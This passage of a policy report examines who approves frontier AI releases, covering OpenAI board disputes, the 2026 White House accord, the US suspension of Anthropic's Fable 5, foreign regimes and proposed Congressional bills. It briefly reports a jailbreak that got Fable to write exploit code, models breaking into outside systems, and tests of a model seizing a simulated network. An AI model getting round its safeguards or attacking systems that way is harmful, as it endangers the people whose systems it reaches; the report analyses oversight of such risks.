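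Another dispute, in 2023, concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper successor to GPT-4. Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said the model did not need to go before the safety board. She checked with the company's top lawyer, who denied saying so. Murati repeated this account under oath in a recorded deposition, which the court saw in 2026 during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered no. A misunderstanding is possible, since she had not heard the original conversation herself. A written ruling on whether the model needed review would have settled the matter quickly.

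These episodes contributed to the directors' distrust of Altman, whom they dismissed in November 2023. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within five days. The directors' ultimate power over releases was to replace the chief executive, and they found it almost impossible to use.

The weakness was in enforcing the rule that required the joint board's approval, not in the rule itself. Microsoft had a copy of the model and servers to run it on, with no check for approval. If the servers had required a signature from the board, whoever launched the Indian test would have had to either ask the board or knowingly bypass the check. The directors also had no register of the board's approvals, so they relied on the chief executive's word.

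Both companies also stood to gain from a quick launch. Microsoft hoped Bing would take users from Google, and OpenAI needed Microsoft's money and computers. They were in a similar position to the two officials in Schikora's bribery experiment, who could each block a deal that paid them both. A third member with no stake in the launch, such as a university or a public body, might have asked for the test to stop. The companies have published too little about the board's members and votes for outsiders to tell how often it worked as intended.

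### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
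2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The structure is sensible because the people who run the controls do not make the final judgment on whether they work, and the chief executive is not the auditor's only channel to the directors. It could be a considerable improvement for xAI, whose published rules named no approver, but it changes less for OpenAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

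But the accord does not transfer release authority. The auditor judges the company's controls, not whether a particular model should be released, and neither the auditor nor the government can veto a release. The accord creates no legal requirements and states no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and promised on the same day not to restrict the technology, though the text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

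Board committees may also be weaker at some companies than at others. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace any director who opposes him, even an independent one. OpenAI's committee can at least cite the company's agreements with two states.

The signatories disagreed about how much the accord had achieved. Basu reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Shri Narayanan of the University of Southern California told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balanced innovation with regulation. Robin Jia, also at the university, doubted that it was wise to trust companies so much to police themselves after the summer's hacking incidents.

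The accord had no dates at first. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Trump then created the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, to be headed by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. On 3 December the task force met the companies and agreed a timetable, which is set out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). SpaceX now takes xAI's place.

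| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of 2026 | Choose an outside auditor |
| End of 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Bring in minimum internal standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent directors to check that the company is keeping to the accord |

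*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists the auditor deadline among the week's main developments in AI policy. All six companies accepted the deadline, which gave them four weeks to choose an auditor. The commitment on board committees is weaker, since the White House said only that each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

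The pledges remain voluntary, but the presence of the Federal Trade Commission's chairman could matter because the agency can act against companies that deceive consumers. A company that advertised its independent audit and then interfered with it might face a legal case. Such a case would enforce the accord indirectly, and only after the release.

Audit firms have asked to be regulated themselves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors and calls the lack of an answer a giant loophole. She runs a company that sells accredited assessments, so she would gain from a rule that favoured accredited firms. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. The Gujarat experiment supports both arguments, since AI companies will choose and pay their auditors,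 as the factories there did before the reform.

Auditors may also lack the necessary expertise. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. An ordinary technology auditor can check that a company ran its tests and recorded the results, but may not be able to tell whether those tests would reveal a model that deceives its users. A company with four weeks to hire an auditor may well settle for this easier kind of audit.

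The timetable also doesn't connect the audit to any release. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, release a new model in February, receive the report on its controls in June, and still keep every promise in the table. The company could give the audit more force by promising not to release a High or Critical model until the board committee had read a current report and replied to it in writing.

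## What happened when governments began deciding on AI releases?

The White House accord of September 2026 left release decisions with the companies that signed it. Earlier that summer, though, the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models three days after their release and had asked OpenAI to keep its next model from most customers. It did this without a licensing law, while denying that it approved releases.

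### From Mythos to the June order

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, instead of releasing it to the public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and Anthropic wanted defenders to use it first. *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* counts eleven named launch partners.

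The White House began planning its own controls within weeks. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported on 5 May that some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not to block them. The same day, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In the final version of his order, the president asked developers for 30 days of access. The period was 90 days in an early draft, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

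President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave three departments 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, let the government examine it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get it early. Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to those partners, so the public could wait longer. Press reports usually place the 30 days before public release instead.

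Developers may decline to enter this review window. The section on frontier models ends with a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or "preclearance" for new models. The clause does not forbid officials to use powers they already have, and another clause expressly preserves those powers. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a developer could not sue an official who ignored the framework.

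### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable went to the public with strong filters against hacking, while Mythos, which has fewer filters, went only to trusted partners. In the weeks before the release, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards.

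At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as an export-control order to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Quartz (2026) reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes' notice. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The government did not publish the letter.

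Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained what had alarmed officials. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including much weaker ones such as its own Haiku 4.5, and all of them could do it.

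The legal basis was uncertain. In the Lawfare article *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) concludes that Commerce most likely sent an "is informed" letter, which notifies a company that it now needs an export licence. These letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce had used them to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before. Export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export.

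Export control law applies most clearly to a model's weights, because they can be sent across a border. But Fable's weights stayed on the servers, and customers only sent questions and received answers. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if existing law clearly covered it. Rozenshtein still finds the government's legal theory plausible, because some of the model's answers might count as controlled information about cyberattacks.

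Commerce restored access in two steps. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter, which also restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. The order had shut these employees out for two weeks, although some of them might have helped to fix the problem. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

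Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tried the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. The company also promised the government earlier access to important models and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks. The law firm Steptoe describes such promises as conditions of Fable's return.

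### OpenAI waits for a green light

The Fable order withdrew models that were already on sale, but officials intervened before the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of partners because it had "Mythos-like" abilities. This was the government's first such request to an American company before a release.

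OpenAI complied on 26 June. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the preview went to trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which suggests that OpenAI was only notifying officials. But McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026) cites a report that Sam Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". If so, officials were deciding who could use the model as well as when it launched.

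GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for hacking in the company's own tests. It found flaws in two web browsers but did not build a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI still accepted a phased release because no test covers every way of using a model. The company also said that government control of access should not become the long-term default, because such control keeps good tools from the people who defend computer systems.

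CAISI tested the model further while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, and that night OpenAI announced that it would release the model to everyone on 9 July. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July, a White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing "rest entirely with the companies". But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI itself spoke of a green light from government leaders, after what Altman called a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary.

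### The unpublished framework

The voluntary framework was due at the beginning of August. On 3 August the White House announced that it had met the deadline but would not describe the framework's contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The president's order made the hacking test classified, but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official as saying that the government need not broadcast something merely because it is unclassified.

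Officials showed the text to selected companies the next day. People at or briefed on those meetings told reporters what was in it:

- It covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose national security risks, without clearly defining either condition.
- Models with published weights are exempt.
- During the review, the model has to stay in a high-security environment, with limits on staff access and detailed logs of who opens it.
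- Officials from several parts of the government take part, with no single office in charge.

These details come from Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026). Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to their final form as possible. The government is then more likely to test what customers will get, but companies have less time to fix any faults before release.

The exemption for published weights is a large gap, since nobody can recall weights once they are published. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials were considering closing it. Even then, they would have little influence over Chinese developers. One source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said that the framework works because companies want the US government's "good graces", which Chinese companies do not need.

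Secrecy also leaves some American companies knowing less than others. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, while smaller developers could not find out whether their models were covered. Semafor reports industry worries that these smaller firms may avoid the review because they know too little about it. Even the three companies that commented could not keep or photograph the final version, and one source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September summed up its definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean". Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, describes a coalition of left and right that wants the text published.

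GPT-6 Astra is an example from the arrangement's first weeks. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it would slow the model's development and add tests because it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities. A White House official said OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The government then reviewed Astra under the voluntary process, which Altman called "productive" (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026).

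OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow within days. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that access to the strongest hacking abilities remained limited to a small group of testers. OpenAI's safety overview describes the company's own tests and protections at length but does not cover what the government tested or concluded, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials asked for any changes.

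In mid-October the framework was still unpublished. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) says it is unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether companies may share models with foreign governments. Axios reported in September that the framework has no procedure for publicly disclosing real-world incidents caused by models before their release, though such incidents had dominated the summer's news.

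### Is it a licensing system?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the government now licenses frontier models. Its author, Adam Conner, who heads technology policy at the think tank, says officials set the standard for a model, choose who gets it early and decide when the public may have it, without authority from Congress. The criteria are secret, and companies have no formal way to appeal. Conner thinks the Fable order made the other steps compulsory in practice, because every developer had seen what could happen to one that refused.

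While GPT-5.6 was awaiting release, Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, also concluded that the reviews amounted to licensing. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, complained of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" (Fortune, 2026). The White House replies that the reviews are voluntary and that companies decide when to release their models.

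The White House is formally right, since no law required OpenAI to ask the government, and it could have released GPT-5.6 to everybody on 26 June. But although OpenAI did not want a limited preview, it had just seen a rival lose its best models in one evening, and it waited until it heard from the government. A review window becomes an approval requirement in practice if the developer is afraid to release without an answer when the window closes.

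The evidence for a lasting system is weaker. The two clearest interventions came within two weeks of each other, before the framework existed. With Astra, OpenAI itself imposed the first restraint. Officials may now only test and advise, or companies may have learned to settle objections in private. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the framework is unpublished.

### The best defence of the Fable order

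David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, publicly defended the order. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a serious jailbreak, that Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the administration turned to export control reluctantly, as a last resort.

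The design of the two models makes this argument stronger. Anthropic thought Mythos too dangerous for the public, and Fable differed only in its filters. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* argues that if users could easily get round those filters, Fable could pose risks that would prompt a government to intervene if they came from another technology. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models does not fully answer this, because Haiku 4.5 has no greater hacking ability for its filters to block, whereas a small hole in Fable's filters might lead to a bigger one. An official who had just learned of the hole could not know how far it went.

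Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that without wider safety regulation, the Commerce Department may also have had no option except private, one-off orders. The order did lead to a stronger filter, and Commerce lifted the order within three weeks.

This defence justifies a short emergency suspension better than it justifies the rest. Once testers had examined the jailbreak, the government could have published at least an outline of their findings. The danger looks small on the published evidence, because Anthropic found that the jailbreak exposed no unique hacking ability and CAISI reportedly thought even the original filter was strong. But that evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on the market, and the government has not replied to it in detail.

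In its June statement, Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe deployments under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a similar proposal in an essay days before the order that included outside assessment and protection against political favouritism.

### How approval can reward or punish a company

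An official with power over releases can hurt a company without refusing a release. A three-week delay may be enough for a rival to win the company's customers. The official can also ask for more tests, leave the company off the list of trusted partners, or clear a competitor's similar model faster. Each step could have a safety reason, so the company would find it hard to prove bad faith.

Anthropic's history with the administration made people suspicious of the export order. In February the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the armed forces could use its models, and they were still fighting in court in June. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities.

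The request to OpenAI two weeks later is evidence that Anthropic was not the only target, although that request led to a limited launch, while the order to Anthropic led to a shutdown. Steptoe reports that Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. When the criteria are secret, nobody can check whether officials would have treated another company the same way, even if those officials are honest.

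Conner describes worse possibilities. A president could let one party's national committee use a powerful new model before an election and deny it to the other party's. He could hold back a company's model while clearing one from a firm in which his family had invested. Officials could also demand changes to a model's political answers as a condition of release. Fortune (2026) quotes Lutnick as saying that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. He may have meant only protection against hackers, but a company that needed his consent would have reason to interpret the phrase broadly.

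These abuses are hypothetical, and Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate or that another administration might have done the same. He would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possible override by Congress.

Any party in power has an incentive to use approval for other ends. That incentive grows with the value of the product, and frontier models are extremely valuable. Even Sacks saw a danger in going further. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that after the request to OpenAI, he warned against departing from the president's policy of winning the AI race through innovation.

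### China tests services before registering them

China requires many public AI services to get explicit approval before launch. Its Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register before offering it to the public in mainland China. The measures do not cover models that a company only develops or uses internally.

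The provider first tests its service against a national standard, or pays someone else to do so. It then sends the results, along with documents such as its list of blocked words and its test questions, to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The provincial office examines the application and may run its own tests on the model. If it is satisfied, the central office reviews the application and must also consent. An app that only calls a registered model goes through a simpler local procedure.

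The standard lists 31 risks, including incitement against the state, discrimination and infringement of privacy. Testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. The 5% limit stops developers from passing by making the model refuse almost everything.

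A test of this size is fairly precise, since a model that gives unacceptable answers to 12% of such questions would pass only about 3% of the time. But much of the test's content serves political control, and a model can pass while being excellent at hacking. China's example therefore shows that a government can write measurable release criteria, but not that these criteria would prevent the dangers that worried Washington.

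The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. These figures show that compulsory approval need not stop a domestic industry, but not how many applicants gave up or weakened their products to pass. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that his firm had failed the first time for unclear reasons, asked its peers what to change, and passed after a process that took months.

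The rules have since tightened. The test requirements became a formal national standard in November 2025. In December, the regulator proposed extra security assessments for companion chatbots with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. An amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, commits the state to stronger monitoring of AI risks.

### India's permission rule lasted two weeks

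On 1 March 2024, India's technology ministry told internet platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Days earlier, Google's Gemini chatbot had offended officials with an answer about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist.

The ministry did not explain how to apply, how it would judge a model, or how long it would take. Nearly every AI model is unreliable in some respect, so the rule could have covered almost all of them. Entrepreneurs protested, and within days the responsible minister wrote on social media that only large platforms needed permission and start-ups did not. The text contained no such exemption. Because it was only an advisory, it was doubtful whether anyone was legally required to obey it.

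On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory, dropping the permission requirement and asking platforms to label unreliable models instead. The quick reversal prevented much harm, but it left India with no record of approvals to learn from. Officials had announced the power to refuse releases before deciding the criteria for approving them.

### Europe can recall a model but need not approve it

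Under the AI Act, a developer can release a general-purpose model in the European Union without the European Commission's consent. The Act imposes duties on the developer and lets the Commission act if something goes wrong. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning dangers large enough to affect the whole EU market, and, as Axios notes, report serious incidents to regulators.

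Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents and evaluate a model through its own experts, with access to the source code if necessary. If a developer fails to meet its duties or an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores such a demand up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

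The developer has procedural rights. Before making a decision, the Commission must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond. In an emergency it can act at once, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The Commission must give the exact grounds for its decision and explain how to challenge it. The developer can challenge a final decision in the EU's courts.

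The power is only four months old, so it is too early to say how well it works. The regulator acts on a product already in use, as California's DMV did when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026. If a model's weights have already been published, a recall could only stop European companies from offering the model.

### What an approver owes the company

The table compares these cases on the four things a developer most needs to know.

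| Case | Criteria | Deadline | Reasons | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order on Fable and Mythos | None published | None | No specific reasons in the letter, according to Anthropic | Very limited |
| US request on GPT-5.6 | None published | None | General security concerns | No formal decision to appeal |
| US voluntary framework | Unpublished, with a classified hacking threshold | Up to 30 days | Unknown | None in the executive order |
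| Chinese registration | Detailed standard for content and safety | None in the measures | Sometimes unclear to applicants | General administrative law |
| Indian advisory | None | None | Not specified | None specified |
| EU recall power | Legal duties and serious systemic risk | Normally at least ten working days to respond | Exact grounds required | EU courts |

The United States cannot easily publish all its criteria, because a published hacking test could teach attackers what to look for and help developers train their models to pass. But officials could keep the test questions secret and still publish the kinds of danger they test for, who decides, and what happens if a model fails. They could also tell each developer privately how its model scored.

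A deadline for government review needs a rule for what happens when it passes. China's measures set no deadline for the decision, so a developer cannot plan its launch. The American framework limits the review to 30 days, but a company that fears retaliation may still wait for a sign of approval. A written notice that the review had ended without objection would solve this, provided the government could not later punish the release without new evidence. In Anthropic's case, officials had taken part in testing Fable before the launch but left no public record of what they had accepted, so nobody outside could judge how much difference the Amazon report had made.

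Engineers as well as lawyers need to know the reasons for an order. Anthropic at first had only spoken evidence of the jailbreak and had to work out which report had prompted it to be restricted. Appeal rights are weaker still, because the 2018 export law exempts most decisions under it from the usual statute on judicial review. That leaves a company mainly with constitutional claims. An informal request is even harder to challenge, because if the White House never grants permission, a judge has no refusal to examine.

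Speed is the best argument for the American method, but the European rules show that an emergency power can come with safeguards. Commerce could have suspended Fable that Friday evening and attached the Amazon report to its letter. The order could also have expired after two weeks unless the department published its reasons. Anthropic's engineers would then have known what to fix, and officials would have had to defend their judgement while people still remembered the dispute.

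## What powers would proposed laws and standards bodies give an outside approver?

The Commerce Department could have given Anthropic detailed reasons for the Fable order and set an expiry date, but no law clearly required it to. Members of Congress have since written bills that would impose such duties on officials. One would also bar developers from releasing a frontier model without the government's consent.

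In September 2026, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators wanted AI companies to have a duty of care and the government to have the power to block unsafe models. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws. Two days later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, asked the Senate for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. They also wanted states to remain free to add stricter rules.

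Congress had passed none of the bills by 5 December 2026. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### A test result that settles nothing

The proposed approvers would probably all try to stop a model that had clearly failed its tests, but the designs differ more when the tests are inconclusive.

Suppose a developer gives an outside approver a new frontier model 30 days before launch. Under the rules, a model is too dangerous if it succeeds in more than 10% of attempts to take over a simulated company network without human help. The approver's staff spend most of the month building the simulation, and can then run only ten attempts a day. By the last afternoon they have run 40 attempts, and the model has succeeded in three, or 7.5%.

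The model's true success rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 20%. If it kept succeeding 7.5% of the time, the staff would need about 600 attempts in total to be reasonably confident that the true rate was below the limit. The remaining 560 would take eight more weeks, but the developer wants to launch on Monday.

### What the bills would do on Monday

The table compares the main bills, using the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

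| Bill | Who decides | When | By what test | If the approver stays silent | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Before release | Evaluations by independent verification organisations | The release may not go ahead | Courts can normally review a refusal |
| SAFE AI Act draft (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | The Commerce Secretary can block a release | Before internal use or release | Government safety standards and government testers | The release may go ahead if the model meets the standards | The sponsors promise due process |
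| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | The developer, unless the Commerce Secretary issues an emergency order | At any time, even during development | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | The release goes ahead | A hearing in the department, then federal court |
| Warner's bill | The developer, after giving an AI Safety Board access | 45 days before release | The board's own examination | The release goes ahead | Access alone involves no refusal to appeal |

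Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Under this bill, the model in the example could not launch on Monday because its developer lacked the required approval. The regulator would not have to prove that the model was dangerous.

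The developer could sue if the regulator never answered. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally governs how federal agencies make decisions, a court can order an agency to act if it has delayed unreasonably, unless Congress has provided otherwise. But such a lawsuit could easily take longer than eight weeks, so it would mainly help against an agency that ignored applications for many months.

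The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. The evaluators could start building the network simulation during the model's training, much as official vaccine laboratories prepare in advance, and might then have finished all 600 attempts by the launch date. Testing before internal use would also cover some of the period in which models have already broken into outside systems. But evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share their outlook, which was one of the concerns about the FAA and Boeing.

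If the result were still inconclusive, the outcome would depend on who had the burden of proof. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Representative Celeste Maloy says that developers should be able to "show they've done their homework" before wide use. If the law required the developer to show that the model met the standard, three successes in forty would not be enough. But Jacobs says the bill's emergency power is for a "serious and immediate danger", which the government might struggle to prove. The sponsors are still asking for comments, so they have time to settle who must prove what.

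The SAFE AI Act would give officials some influence over development as well as release. Hashim and colleagues report that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. It could also require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Most of these measures would start 18 months after the bill became law, but the emergency power would be available almost at once.

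Schiff may have been interested in a similar arrangement. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard and said the law should require them. The MONITOR Act's approver would have more power to refuse than the SAFE AI Act's, but less knowledge of its own, because the act relies on private verifiers for evidence. Combining government testing with required consent would be stronger than either bill and would also need the most staff.

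### An emergency order that expires

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would leave the release decision with the developer. A large developer would have to publish a framework describing how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally, and hire an outside auditor each year to check that it follows the framework. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored the bill. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was one of its five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

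Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also retain a licensed verification organisation. The verifier judges whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The verifier cannot itself stop the release, but the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that a verifier must refer any imminent catastrophic risk it finds to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

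The Secretary can. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or other serious crime, or a model that escapes control. If the Secretary thinks such a risk is present or impending, the procedure is as follows:

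1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The developer must first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide, and must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that is sooner.
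4. To keep the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings before the provisional order lapses. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which may overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force meanwhile unless the court decides otherwise.

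In the example, the model would launch on Monday unless the Secretary intervened. Three successes in forty might justify a provisional order, because the legal standard is risk, not certainty. But the order would last at most 45 days, and the remaining tests would take 56. If the developer asked for a hearing on the first day, the order would lapse by day 37. The Secretary would then have to make a formal finding from unfinished tests or allow the launch. A second provisional order would require materially different facts, which the new test results might or might not provide.

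The procedure would have corrected many of the faults of the Fable order. An emergency order must identify the model, describe the dangerous circumstances, state what would end the restriction and, where a repair is possible, describe the repair. The Secretary can restrict particular users or uses instead of the whole model, and must send Congress a copy of the order within three days. A developer that ignored an order for all 45 days could owe up to $450 million for a single violation, and wilful violations would be crimes.

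Emergency orders would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could get around this clause by citing a lesser danger, such as a small leak of controlled technology, and using another law. The clause covers orders based "in substantial part" on catastrophic risk, so a court would have to examine the official's real reasons.

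The bill might not have helped Anthropic's main defence, which was that other models could do what the jailbroken Fable did. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can find elsewhere, unless the source is another general-purpose AI model. This seems sensible, since otherwise each developer could excuse its own dangerous models by pointing to its rivals'. But it could also lead officials to block one model while equally capable ones stayed on sale.

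The Secretary makes the final decision and must consult the department's Under Secretary for AI Security, whom the Secretary appoints, but does not need that official's agreement. This makes an elected government answerable for a consequential decision, but it repeats the arrangement at the FAA, where managers overruled their technical experts. Congress would at least receive any technical assessment of the model, so its members could see whether the Secretary had disregarded it.

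The private verifiers have mixed incentives. The developer hires them, as Gujarat's factories once hired their auditors. But a verifier loses its licence if a model it approved turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the fault and recommended a suitable repair that the developer failed to make. That gives verifiers a good reason to write down awkward findings. However, the bill protects them from lawsuits over catastrophes except in cases of wilful misconduct, so a merely careless verifier would not have to compensate the victims.

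Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, though Hashim and colleagues report that the two are still talking. The July version would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency, audits and incident reporting on catastrophic risks. The revised version does not override stronger state laws. It still contains no binding federal safety standards, so developers would have little warning of how dangerous a system must be before the Secretary would act.

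### A reviewer who runs out of time

Senator Mark Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would create an AI Safety Board with access to models 45 days before release. On 29 September 2026, he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block, and Ted Cruz objected. Warner promised to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

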